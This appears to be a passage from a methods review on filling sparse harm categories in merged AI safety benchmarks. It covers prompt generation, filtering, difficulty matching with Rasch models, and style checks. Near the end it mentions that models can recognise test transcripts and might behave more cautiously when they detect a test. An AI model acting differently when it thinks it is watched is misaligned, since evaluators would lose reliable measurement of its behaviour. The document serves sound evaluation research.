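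A third method is to divide the categories into narrower topics before writing any prompts. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used a model to expand ALERT's 32 categories into about 300 topics in *SAGE-RT*, a paper from the security company Enkrypt AI. They worried that catch-all categories such as "other sexual content" hid specific harms that a generator would miss. A model then wrote articles, blog posts and similar texts on each topic, and another model extracted requests from them. An article about a crime usually mentions preparations and side issues that nobody listed in advance, so the requests can cover more of the subject. The method produced 51,000 prompts, about 170 per topic.

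| Method | Example | Starting material | Prompts produced | Main source of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | MLCommons v0.5 | 725 handwritten fragments | 43,090 | Sentence form and names of groups |
| Templates and paraphrasing | ALERT | Templates and word lists | About 5,000 | Inserted words and phrasing |
| Topic tree | SAGE | 32 categories | 51,000 | Narrower topics and types of request |

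Topic trees seem the most useful of the three for a sparse category, because they make the model write about different things. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using a model to propose topics for each risk and then expand them into scenes. But a topic tree only adds detail within existing categories, and any topic the model doesn't propose will probably be missing from the prompts.

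### Prompts based on real incidents

Researchers can give a model outside material so that its prompts depend less on what it invents. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) bases its safety prompts on a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In each round, a model proposes subtopics that earlier rounds have not covered, and the system retrieves matching incidents. The model then writes prompts from these incidents, and automatic checks test whether each prompt is in scope, supported by the source and good enough to use.

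Three small models answer the surviving candidates, and their results steer the next round towards topics and difficulty levels that the pool lacks. The final safety set has 830 prompts written from the source material and 938 prompt variants. Two people independently labelled 200 of these as safe, borderline or unsafe, and agreed on 93.5%. One chose safe and the other unsafe in only two cases. This is good evidence that the prompts are harmful, but the annotators didn't check harm categories.

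QCRI, the Qatari research institute behind SSP-Bench, describes two further filters, one of which drops candidates too close to prompts in public datasets such as BeaverTails. This filter would suit a merged dataset well because it would keep a team from adding prompts it already has.

The other filter drops candidates that all the small models refuse or all of them answer. This helps to separate strong models from weak ones, which is the purpose of SSP-Bench, but it could leave a category almost empty if models refuse nearly every request about that harm. In their final selection, Deniz and colleagues favour prompts that are difficult, divide the models, and differ from existing prompts and from each other, but they don't use balance between harms as a criterion. A team with quotas would have to apply such a selection separately within each category, as Zheng and colleagues did when they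 chose the hardest items for a second version of USB.

Incident records have their own imbalance. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) used 13 incidents in education and had a model write five harmful prompts for each. Most of the 65 prompts concern cheating, because most of the incidents did. Five prompts per incident gave a larger dataset with about the same proportions. Incidents also can't supply prompts about harms that nobody has yet reported. (An appendix to *SSP-Bench* says that its safety prompts draw on existing red-teaming collections. If so, they probably inherit some of the gaps in those collections as well.)

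### What can go wrong

Repetition is the most familiar problem with model-generated prompts. Kumar and colleagues criticize an earlier generator for starting many prompts with the same phrase and reusing the same formats. Similarity filters catch the worst cases. SSP-Bench's filter compares prompts by meaning and removes near-duplicates, which score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But a hundred requests about shoplifting from different kinds of shop could all pass such a filter. Annotators who see one item at a time may not notice the repetition either, so somebody has to read the whole category, as SORRY-Bench's collectors did.

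A generated prompt may also name a harm without asking for anything harmful. For example, a model asked for prompts about insider trading might write a question about how insider trading works, which any finance textbook explains. A classifier given only the prompt may accept it because it contains the right words. Testing the prompt on several models, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a better check because the answers will show that the prompt asks for nothing harmful. But a harmful request that every model refuses also produces only safe answers. A person can easily tell these two cases apart, so it makes sense to have people read the rejected prompts in sparse categories before deleting them.

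Models may refuse to write about the most serious harms. Kumar and colleagues found that two models advertised as "uncensored" still declined many tasks. Shortages caused by refusals are visible in the category counts. The problem is harder to notice when a model fulfils only the mildest requests, because the category can then reach its quota with prompts that no expert would find alarming. Making more requests would only add similar prompts.

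Researchers can also write prompts by hand. *UnifiedAttack* (2026), a benchmark of 495 requests for models that produce both text and images, includes 92 handwritten requests about fake visual evidence, such as forged documents, because existing benchmarks largely neglected this harm. Writing that many by hand is manageable for one missing category, but it would be too much work to repeat for fifty.

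Finally, the filters may have the same blind spots as the generator. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of SALAD-Bench depends largely on its automatic filters. Adding more filters helps less if they make the same errors. If three models each wrongly accept 10% of bad candidates, all three will accept only 0.1% of them when their errors are independent, but 10% when they always make the same errors.

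A filter's list of harms can also be too short. Deniz and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a second judge of models' answers. It has no category for manipulation, harassment or toxicity and tended to label such answers safe. A team that used it to screen candidate prompts for a sparse harassment category would probably lose many good ones and might blame the generator. The team can test for this by first running some handwritten harassment prompts through the filter. If the filter rejects most of them, the team needs a different one before generating more prompts.

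## Are the added prompts as difficult as the sourced ones?

A safety prompt is difficult if models often comply with it. When a team fills gaps in a merged dataset, the new prompts may be more or less difficult than those it took from earlier datasets. If they are, compliance rates for different harms aren't comparable, because most of the new prompts are in the categories that were sparse.

Suppose a model complies with 20% of sourced prompts and 10% of added prompts in every category. All the fraud prompts are sourced, while 80% of the self-harm prompts are added. The model then complies with 20% of the fraud prompts and 12% of the self-harm prompts (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10%), so it looks safer on self-harm even though its compliance rate for each type of prompt is the same in both categories. If the added prompts were more difficult than the sourced ones, the model would wrongly look weaker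 in the categories with few sourced prompts.

The mismatch can also distort comparisons between models if it is larger for some than for others. For example, a second model might comply with 16% of both kinds of prompt. It would be four points safer than the first model on sourced prompts but would look four points worse on the self-harm category as built. If fraud and self-harm count equally, the two models would tie at 16% overall.

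### USB's higher compliance rate

The clearest published comparison of a pool with its completed version comes from USB, the benchmark for models that accept images. Average compliance across ten models was 26.2% on the pooled source datasets and 53.3% on USB's main set, most of which is generated. Zheng and colleagues changed several other things between the two measurements, so the gap alone doesn't show that the generated items are much more difficult.

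Part of the rise in the compliance rate from 26.2% to 53.3% probably comes from removing easy items. Zheng and colleagues discarded items that every screening model had answered safely, which raises the rate even without new prompts. The 26.2% probably includes those items, since it almost exactly matches the average of the source datasets' own rates, weighted by their original sizes (about 26.1%). If the discarded items made up 51% of the pool, removing them would be enough to produce the whole rise, assuming that the same models did the screening and the scoring. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many they removed.

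The mix of images and text also changed. Most existing tests use risky text, whereas USB's main set has nearly equal numbers of all four combinations of risky and harmless-looking images and text. On public-safety risks, the ten models complied with about 37% of the items with openly risky text, whatever the image showed, compared with 66% of those that paired a risky image with harmless-looking text and 75% of those in which both looked harmless. If, hypothetically, 90% of the pooled items had risky text, moving to an even split would raise average compliance from about 40% to 54% at these rates, even if sourced and generated items of the same type were equally difficult.

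Zheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite new items that failed to draw an unsafe answer. In their trial, compliance rose from zero to between 42.8% and 65.4%, depending on the model tested. Revision can evidently make items much more difficult, but the trial doesn't show that generated items are difficult in general. A person rewriting the same questions with the same aim might have done as well.

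Selecting items for success also affects some models more than others. For a second set, USB-Hard, Zheng and colleagues took the 15 items with the highest compliance from each pairing of a risk with an image-text combination. The ten-model average rose from 53.3% to 72.7%, but the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 15.6% to 18.3%. Items that most models get wrong are not necessarily the ones that a cautious model gets wrong. (The order of the models stayed much the same.)

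USB contains what is needed for a fairer comparison. Zheng and colleagues labelled every item with its source, and many of the pairings have both sourced and generated items. But the paper doesn't report compliance by source.

### Generated questions in reading tests

The most careful comparison of human-written and generated test items, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), concerns reading comprehension. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of parts of two datasets: CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negated statement, and DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic based on a passage. For the comparison, they kept only generated items that one researcher judged valid and for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer. They then gave the human and generated versions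 to five models.

The generated questions were mostly easier. The models' accuracy was 0.4 to 14.3 percentage points higher on the generated version of CondaQA, and their scores were 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version of DROP. CondaQA's stricter measure gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and for three edited versions of it. By this measure, Llama 3.3 was the best of the five models on the human version (51%) and the worst on the generated one (36%). Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human ones, even for ranking models.

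There are reasons to be cautious about both results. The human questions in the DROP comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them and 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 questions from the original test set. It scored 84.8 on the generated questions, so for this model they were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. Gill and colleagues rule out a scoring bug but don't find a full explanation for the discrepancy.

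The ranking result is also based on little data. Each version of CondaQA had only about 44 sets of passages, so Llama's 15-point drop has a standard error of about 10 points. On DROP's main score, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions.

Reading comprehension differs greatly from refusing harmful requests, and a generator could easily behave differently in the two settings, but one finding probably carries over. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers which items better followed the written guidelines, and the researchers often preferred the generated ones. The guidelines described what makes an item valid, which has little to do with how many models fail it. Similarly, people who check that a safety prompt is harmful and belongs in its category may not notice that almost every model refuses it.

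### Does the acceptance rule decide the direction?

Gill and colleagues kept items that were valid and found them mostly easier than human-written ones. The benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, who selected for items that drew unsafe answers, ended up more difficult. This suggests that the difficulty of added prompts may depend less on who writes them than on the rule for keeping them.

An invented example shows how this could work. A generator writes equal numbers of blunt prompts, with which a typical model complies 5% of the time, and subtle prompts, with which it complies 40% of the time. The team can then choose among these rules:

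| Rule for keeping a prompt | Blunt prompts kept | Subtle prompts kept | Compliance with the kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 22.5% |
| A filter rates it as harmful | 90% | 50% | 17.5% |
| At least one of ten models complies | 40% | 99% | 30% |

If the sourced prompts had a compliance rate of 22.5%, the same generator would produce prompts that are easier than the sourced ones under the harmfulness filter and more difficult under the ten-model test. The last row assumes that the ten models respond independently, which real models don't.

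The 30% figure is for models that weren't used in the screening. For the ten screening models, it would be about 32%, because the rule keeps some prompts on which one of them happened to comply. The difference is small in this example, but it grows if the team keeps only the most successful prompts. A team should therefore measure difficulty on models that it didn't use to choose the prompts.

The published evidence fits the hypothesis only loosely. USB and the reading study differ in subject, format and generator as well as in their acceptance rules. DROP seems to offer a better check, because its human writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, couldn't answer, while Gill and colleagues set no such condition for the generated ones. If the hypothesis is right, the generated questions should be easier, as they were in the main comparison. But the 1,000 ordinary DROP questions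 had also met the BiDAF condition, and GPT-4o scored about the same on them as on the generated ones. Perhaps questions that a weak, old model can't answer aren't especially hard for a strong, new one. If so, prompts selected because 2024 models handled them badly may not be especially difficult for 2026 models.

SALAD-Bench used both kinds of rule. Li and colleagues chose the base questions with a harmfulness filter, which they applied to both sourced and generated questions. For another subset, they made about 240,000 disguised versions of base questions and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe answers. GPT-4's compliance rate was 6.5% on the base set and 19.7% on this subset, and Gemini Pro's was 11.7% and 80.0%. These increases reflect both the disguises and the selection, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the selection rule alone.

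A team could test the hypothesis directly by generating one batch of prompts, applying a harmfulness filter to one copy and a compliance test to another, and giving both selections to new models. None of these studies did that. Given the arithmetic, the acceptance rule very likely has some effect, but the size of that effect in real datasets is unknown and may be smaller than the differences between generators.

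### Results by provenance

No published safety benchmark seems to report compliance rates separately for sourced and added prompts in the same categories. SALAD-Bench would be a good first dataset for this comparison because Li and colleagues tracked where its questions came from. But their main results cover the whole base set, and nobody appears to have used the source labels to compare sourced and added prompts.

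The overall compliance rate doesn't show whether the generated questions are as difficult as the sourced ones. With 72% of the questions generated, GPT-4's overall rate of 6.5% could have come from complying with 10.2% of the sourced questions and 5.1% of the generated ones, or with 3.8% and 7.5%, respectively.

The dataset is large enough that the standard error of the difference for GPT-4 would be about 0.4 percentage points, so even a gap of one or two points would be detectable. But the added and sourced prompts probably cover different harms. If the generator produced more of the prompts on labour issues and the sources supplied more of those on hate speech, an overall comparison would mix the effect of a prompt's origin with the effect of its harm category, so the comparison has to be made within categories.

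Even then, the answer would apply mainly to SALAD-Bench, because another source or generator could give a different result.

### A matched test

A sound test compares sourced and added prompts in the same categories, using the same models and the same judge. People can easily underestimate the need for a common judge. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks fell into three groups, which they interpret as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

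These groups also match the scoring methods. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the first group. A classifier and a text-comparison model scored the two in the second, and a search for set phrases scored the two in the third. AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, was in the third group with a health benchmark rather than with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The groups may therefore partly reflect how the responses were scored. If a team scored its sourced prompts with the original datasets' judges and its added prompts with a new one, it could easily mistake a difference between judges for a difference in difficulty.

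The two sets of prompts should also be about equally harmful. A model may comply with an added prompt because the prompt is subtle or because it asks for something fairly harmless, and the compliance rate doesn't distinguish these cases. People who don't know where each prompt came from could check this by rating how harmful each one is.

It also makes sense to report results separately for any model that wrote or screened the prompts. Gill and colleagues tested models from several families because earlier work had found that models can score unusually well on tests they generated.

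The results can then be analysed with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts each answer from the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. In the usual version, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, the chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. A version for comparing sourced and added prompts is

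logit P(comply) = θ_model − b_category − γ·added

P(comply) is the probability that a given model complies with a given prompt. The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. θ_model is the model's general tendency to comply. b_category is the category's resistance to compliance, so models usually refuse requests in a category with a high value. The variable "added" is 1 for an added prompt and 0 for a sourced one.

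The quantity γ is how much lower the log-odds of compliance are for added prompts than for sourced ones. If γ is zero, the two kinds are equally difficult. Models comply less with the added prompts if γ is positive and more if it is negative.

For the model that complies with 20% of sourced prompts and 10% of added ones, the odds of compliance are 0.25 and 0.111, so γ is ln(2.25), or about 0.81. The same γ would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 31%, and a rate of 5% to 2.3%. A fixed γ is more realistic than a fixed ten-point gap, which would be impossible for a model that complies with only 5% of sourced prompts.

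### Why some categories need both kinds

The data can't determine γ if every category is entirely sourced or entirely added. Suppose a model complies with 20% of the fraud prompts, which are all sourced, and 10% of the self-harm prompts, which are all added. The two harms could be equally resistant with γ at 0.81, or γ could be zero and self-harm more resistant by 0.81. Testing more models wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because b and γ appear only as a sum in a category where every prompt is added, so both explanations predict the same responses.

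If self-harm had some sourced prompts as well, a team could compare the two kinds directly. A category with only one kind of prompt contributes to the estimate of γ only by helping to measure how readily each model complies in general. This is a problem for rebalancing, because categories with plenty of sourced prompts receive no additions, and the emptiest categories may have no sourced prompts.

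A team can avoid this problem by writing some new prompts for categories that already have enough. These needn't go into the final benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 10% in one model's compliance, a team needs about 200 new prompts and 200 sourced ones, ideally spread over many categories. USB probably meets this requirement already.

### What the simple model leaves out

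The formula treats all sourced prompts in a category as equally difficult to one another, and does the same for added prompts, but real prompts vary a lot. If a hundred models each answer ten sourced and ten added prompts, the team has 2,000 responses but only 20 prompts, and one unusually mild prompt could produce a hundred similar errors. The analysis should include a separate term for each prompt, or at least calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Otherwise, the estimate of γ will look much more precise than it is.

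A Rasch model also assumes that every prompt separates cautious from compliant models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, prompts varied in sharpness by a factor of about ten. They preferred a model that gives each prompt its own sharpness, called discrimination. A Rasch model can still give a useful estimate of the average gap, but a team should check that the estimate doesn't change much under the more flexible model.

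There is also evidence that a single θ per model is too simple. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts to compare two kinds of statistical model. One kind gave each AI model a single general tendency to refuse, and the other gave it separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Separate tendencies predicted held-out responses better, with a log-loss of 0.26 compared with 0.32 for the best single-tendency version (lower is better). If added prompts were mostly direct requests and sourced ones mostly contextual, the simple formula could attribute the effect of request type to provenance. Adding a term for request type would reduce this risk.

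Finally, γ may differ between models. USB-Hard gives some reason to expect this, since selection raised the average rate by 19 points but Claude's by less than three. A team can check by estimating γ separately for each model or family. If the estimates are similar, the mismatch distorts comparisons between harms but hardly affects the ranking of models. If they differ widely, the ranking depends on how many added prompts the benchmark contains.

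Educational testers have a related method for finding questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of test-takers. They match people on overall ability and then compare how the groups do on each question. Stewart and colleagues applied this method to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some HarmBench prompts gave different results for the two companies' models even when the models were matched on overall refusal, but most of these differences disappeared when they were matched on the same type of request. To check generated prompts for bias, a team could match models on their responses to sourced prompts and then test whether models from the generator's own family respond differently to the added ones.

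### Models that answer every prompt alike

All of these methods need models that comply with some prompts and refuse others, but some models don't. A Stanford database includes a Rasch analysis of the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, based on 7,200 human-labelled responses from 31 models to the original 450 prompts, some of them in altered styles such as slang or role play. Eight of the 31 models responded the same way to every prompt they were given.

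The analysis can't assign a definite θ to these eight models. Suppose a model refuses all 232 prompts it is given, which is the average number of responses per model in the database. A true compliance rate of 1% would produce that result about 10% of the time, a rate of 0.1% about 79% of the time, and a rate of zero every time. Since a lower rate always fits better, the best estimate of θ is minus infinity, or plus infinity for a model that always complies. The Stanford analysis places such models at the edge of its scale.

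Models that refuse every sourced and added prompt also contribute nothing to the estimate of γ, because that result is consistent with the added prompts being easier, harder or equally difficult. A matched test on these 31 models would therefore draw on only 23 of them.

The Stanford analysis is otherwise encouraging. Its predictions of held-out responses scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It already includes a term for the condition under which each prompt was given, and that term shifts the odds as γ would. The same approach would work for provenance if SORRY-Bench had a source label for each prompt.

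Other benchmarks share this problem with SORRY-Bench. Stewart and colleagues looked at four refusal datasets in HELM Safety, a widely used suite of tests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average, which left too little variation for a detailed analysis. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also describes ceiling effects in safety tests as substantial. In tests of ability, Zhou and colleagues found that most of the 11 benchmarks they studied had many questions that were too easy for the best models.

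Including weaker models helps because fewer prompts then give the same result for every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded such prompts, but they tested models of many sizes, from about one billion parameters upwards, and kept 438 SORRY-Bench prompts, nearly the full set. However, a γ estimated largely from weak models may not apply to strong ones. In a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they warn that their prompt estimates depend on the models tested and that future models will need new estimates.

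Statistical software can also produce a finite θ for a model that refuses everything if the analyst assumes in advance that extreme values are unlikely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make such assumptions because their estimates of which prompts discriminate best were unstable without them, even with a large collection of models. But for a model that never complies, the resulting θ depends heavily on the assumption. A team should therefore report how many models gave mixed responses, because γ depends on those models.

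### What benchmark teams should publish

Comparing difficulty first requires a provenance label for every prompt. The label should give the source dataset or generator, the team's rule for accepting the prompt, and the models used for screening. Without this information, a reader who finds that the generated prompts are more difficult can't tell whether the generator wrote them that way or the team kept only the difficult ones.

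The second is each model's result on every prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that merging benchmarks makes it harder to trace where test items came from, and its archive's format can store that information alongside each response. An anonymous code for each prompt, its category, its provenance label and each model's outcome are enough to estimate γ, so dangerous prompts don't have to be published.

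Teams should also report every category's score with and without the added prompts. If a model complies with two of a category's ten sourced prompts (20%) and four of its 40 added ones (10%), it scores 12% with the additions and 20% without them. One such category is little evidence of a difference in difficulty, because the 95% confidence interval for the sourced prompts alone runs from about 6% to 51%. But if 20 categories showed the same pattern, the ten-point gap between sourced and added prompts would be more than three times its standard error.

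A category with no sourced prompts can only be scored on added ones. A team could use the γ from other categories to estimate what the rate on sourced prompts would be. With a γ of 0.81, a measured rate of 10% on added prompts would correspond to about 20% on sourced ones. This assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for every harm, which is doubtful, since a generator may write more convincing requests about fraud than about nerve agents. The adjusted rate is best shown next to the measured one, with a note that no sourced prompts in that category support it.

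## Do the added prompts match the sourced ones in wording and style?

Prompts can ask for the same harmful thing in very different ways, such as a blunt command or a long question full of background. If most sourced prompts in a merged dataset are commands and most added ones are questions, the sparse categories that received the added prompts will differ from the others in wording as well as in harm. Any difference in compliance between harms may then be partly due to phrasing.

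### What should the added prompts match?

The sourced prompts often have no common style for the added ones to match. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses prompts from two popular sources, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The HarmBench prompts average 18 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the longest has 39. The harmful WildJailbreak prompts average 142. An added prompt of 80 tokens would match the average of an equal mix of the two but be twice as long as the longest HarmBench prompt.

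The sourced prompts may also have been written by models. Röttger and colleagues found that language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, had generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 safety datasets released since 2023. About half of the 144 datasets in the full review were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. New prompts that match the sourced ones may therefore reproduce the style of GPT-3.5 and a small group of researchers.

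Provenance labels can misstate whether a person or a model wrote the prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the 200 questions in HarmfulQ, one of the datasets that fed into SORRY-Bench, but *AutoRed* (2025) lists HarmfulQ under human-crafted instructions. Anyone who used HarmfulQ as a human baseline for synthetic prompts would be comparing two sets of model-written prompts.

Prompts from real users are a better standard for predicting how a deployed chatbot will behave, but adding them to only some categories creates a new mismatch. The 200-prompt set that Li and colleagues built has 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from logs of real conversations. If the logs supplied a larger share of the prompts for one harm than for another, a comparison of the two harms would also be a comparison of chatbot users with benchmark writers.

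People who intend serious harm may write in yet another style. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. They found many overt signs of bad intent, such as "without getting caught", and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this. That is plausible, but they counted phrases only in the two benchmarks, so the counts can't show how often real attackers use them.

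Added prompts could match the sourced ones perfectly and still leave out the way many people write. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 113 of the 144 datasets are only in English. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in the Global North create most red-teaming datasets, and cite evidence that models judge speakers of African-American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English.

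The right style for the added prompts depends on what the team wants to measure. To compare harms within a benchmark, the team needs about the same mix of styles in every category, even if the mix is unrealistic. To estimate what real users would experience, it needs prompts like the ones those users write, and closely matching the sourced prompts doesn't help if the sourced prompts are artificial.

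### How much does wording change compliance?

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4 rewrite all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts in several styles. They gave the results to eight models from 2023 and 2024. The compliance rates for four of these models were:

| Model | Original commands | Questions | Technical terms | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 49% | 42% |
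| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 34% | 45% | 44% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 27% | 48% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 54% | 83% | 56% |

Phrasing prompts as questions lowered compliance in six of the eight models, by 8 to 13 points in three and by one point in the other three. It raised compliance by two points in the remaining two models. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Slang raised it in four models, lowered it in three and made no difference in one.

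These effects are large enough to distort a comparison between harms. Suppose all the fraud prompts are commands, all the self-harm prompts are questions, and Mistral 7B complies equally often with both harms when the prompts take the same form. At the rates in the table, it would comply with 67% of the fraud prompts and 54% of the self-harm prompts. GPT-4o's compliance rate would be two percentage points higher for self-harm than for fraud.

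Wording can also affect which model looks safer. GPT-4o complied with the original commands five percentage points less often than Llama 3 70B, but four points more often when the prompts used technical terms. The sampling error on each gap is about three points, so the reversal could be partly chance.

Some of the drop for questions may be due to the scoring. The judge had to decide whether each reply fulfilled the original command, even when the model had received a reworded version. If a question drew a general explanation instead of the text that the command had asked for, the judge would probably count the reply as a refusal. Rewording can thus lower the measured compliance rate without making a model more cautious. (Newer models may also react differently to these styles.)

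### What word overlap can and can't show

Xie and colleagues also checked how much their finished prompts overlap with the earlier ones they had collected. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of words. Take the mild prompt "Write a rude note to my neighbour" and compare it with three others:

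| Second prompt | Shared words | Words in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a rude poem about my neighbour | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Invent a cruel nickname for our teacher | 1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Could you help me insult the man next door? | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why this is a poor measure of style. The prompt about the teacher has the same form as the original, a blunt command of seven words, but scores only 0.08 because its topic is different. The last prompt has a similar aim to the original but scores zero.

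Of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, 26 are identical to an earlier prompt. Xie and colleagues also compared each of the 440 with all 3,656 earlier prompts and found its highest similarity score. These scores averaged 44.5%, and 75 prompts (17%) scored above 80%.

The 44.5% understates the share of an instruction's words that overlap with any earlier prompt, which Xie and colleagues take to be less than half. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in both prompts together. If two prompts have the same number of distinct words and a Jaccard similarity of J, they share 2J/(1 + J) of their words, which is 62% when J is 44.5%. Many of the shared words are probably common ones such as "write" and "a".

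The figures still support the claim that most of SORRY-Bench is new or heavily edited. But they don't show whether the added prompts resemble the sourced ones in style, because a low score could come from either a new topic or an unusual style. The averages also combine sourced and added prompts.

### Better measures of style

A team can start by comparing the added and sourced prompts within each category by word count and by how many are questions, commands or statements. It should compare whole distributions, since an average can hide two very different groups, as with HarmBench and WildJailbreak. These counts are easy to interpret and measure features that can change compliance.

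Variety needs a separate check because each added prompt may look normal while the set is repetitive. *PersonaTeaming* measures variety as 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set repeat one another's words and phrases. Another option is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure how widely the embeddings are spread.

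Prompt length can distort measures of variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed a model that wrote attack prompts over repeated rounds. By round 12, the spread of the embeddings of its prompts for the same harmful behaviour had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs. The drop was smaller when comparing prompts of similar length, so a change in length explains part of it. The exact percentages are less informative because the experiment was set to stop once variety had fallen far enough.

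Added prompts that vary more than the sourced ones are usually an improvement, because matching a repetitive source would reproduce its fault. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to at least one other, with a similarity of 0.95 or more. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

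The team can also use embeddings to measure how far the added prompts are from the sourced ones. It finds the distance from each added prompt to the nearest sourced prompt in the same category, then does the same for each sourced prompt and its nearest sourced neighbour. If the two sets of distances are similar, the added prompts fit in about as well as the sourced ones do. The team has to remove duplicates first, because copies are so close together that any new prompt would look out of place by comparison. Embeddings mostly reflect meaning, so this check may miss differences in spelling or tone.

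### Can a classifier tell the two kinds apart?

A more demanding test is to train a classifier on some of the prompts to tell added ones from sourced ones, then test it on the rest. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve, sometimes written AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier rates a random added prompt as more likely to be added than a random sourced one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

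Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran such a test for a different purpose, to measure how much their training prompts, which came from two older datasets, differed from the prompts in three benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, using equal numbers of prompts from each set. The AUC was 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench, compared with 0.503 for two random halves of the training prompts, where about 0.5 is expected.

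Some of this separation comes from topic. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2% of the training prompts but 12% of the benchmark prompts, for example. A classifier that used only each prompt's category would separate the training prompts from the three benchmarks combined with an AUC of about 0.68, based on the shares that Kumar, Smith and Yadav report for 12 categories. The rest of the separation must come from style or from narrower differences in topic, and the test can't distinguish the two.

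*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) shows that an unmatched comparison can mislead. It tested whether embeddings can separate safe from unsafe responses in two datasets. A simple classifier given only the prompts still scored between 0.68 and 0.83, because safe and unsafe responses tended to follow different prompts. Matching each safe response with an unsafe one lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.55.

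A team should therefore compare added and sourced prompts within one category at a time, although topics can still differ within a category. If all the sourced fraud prompts concern phishing and all the added ones concern fake charities, the classifier will separate them easily whatever their style. Matching prompts on narrower topics would help, as would a second classifier that uses only length, punctuation and common function words such as "the" and "of".

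The test is imprecise when categories are small. With 50 added and 50 sourced prompts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so a score of 0.6 could easily be chance. With five of each, the standard error is about 0.19, which makes the test useless for a single SORRY-Bench category. Averaging the AUC over 20 categories, each with 50 added and 50 sourced prompts, would reduce the standard error to about 0.013.

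A high AUC doesn't prove that the difference matters, because the classifier may be relying only on the full stop at the end of the added prompts. The team should identify which features the classifier uses and check whether they affect compliance. An AUC near 0.5 is also limited evidence that the prompts match, because a better classifier might still detect a difference.

The models under test may notice such differences too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In one question, the researchers asked whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally, with informal tone and spontaneous phrasing as possible signs.

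If the added prompts look more like a test than the sourced ones, a model might behave more cautiously in the originally sparse categories. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognize a test, not whether doing so changes their behavior. Its transcripts also include the models' replies and long coding sessions, so the scores don't show how recognizable a single harmful prompt is as a test.

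### Direct comparisons of human and synthetic prompts

Google's *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful direct comparison for safety. It compares human-written prompts from published datasets with two kinds of synthetic prompts. For the generic kind, the researchers simply asked a model for prompts about medical advice or self-harm. For the grounded kind, a specially trained model first divided each subject into detailed topics. The researchers then searched for documents about real harms and used details such as the country and the social groups affected.

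They gave all the prompts to four models and had another model rate the replies. A reply on medical advice failed if it answered the question without any warning or disclosure. A reply on self-harm failed if it was harmful or risky, which included some replies that left out sources of help. Averaged over the four models, the failure rates were:

| Prompts | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
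| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Grounded synthetic, broader topics | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| Grounded synthetic, detailed topics | 29.8% | 16.5% |

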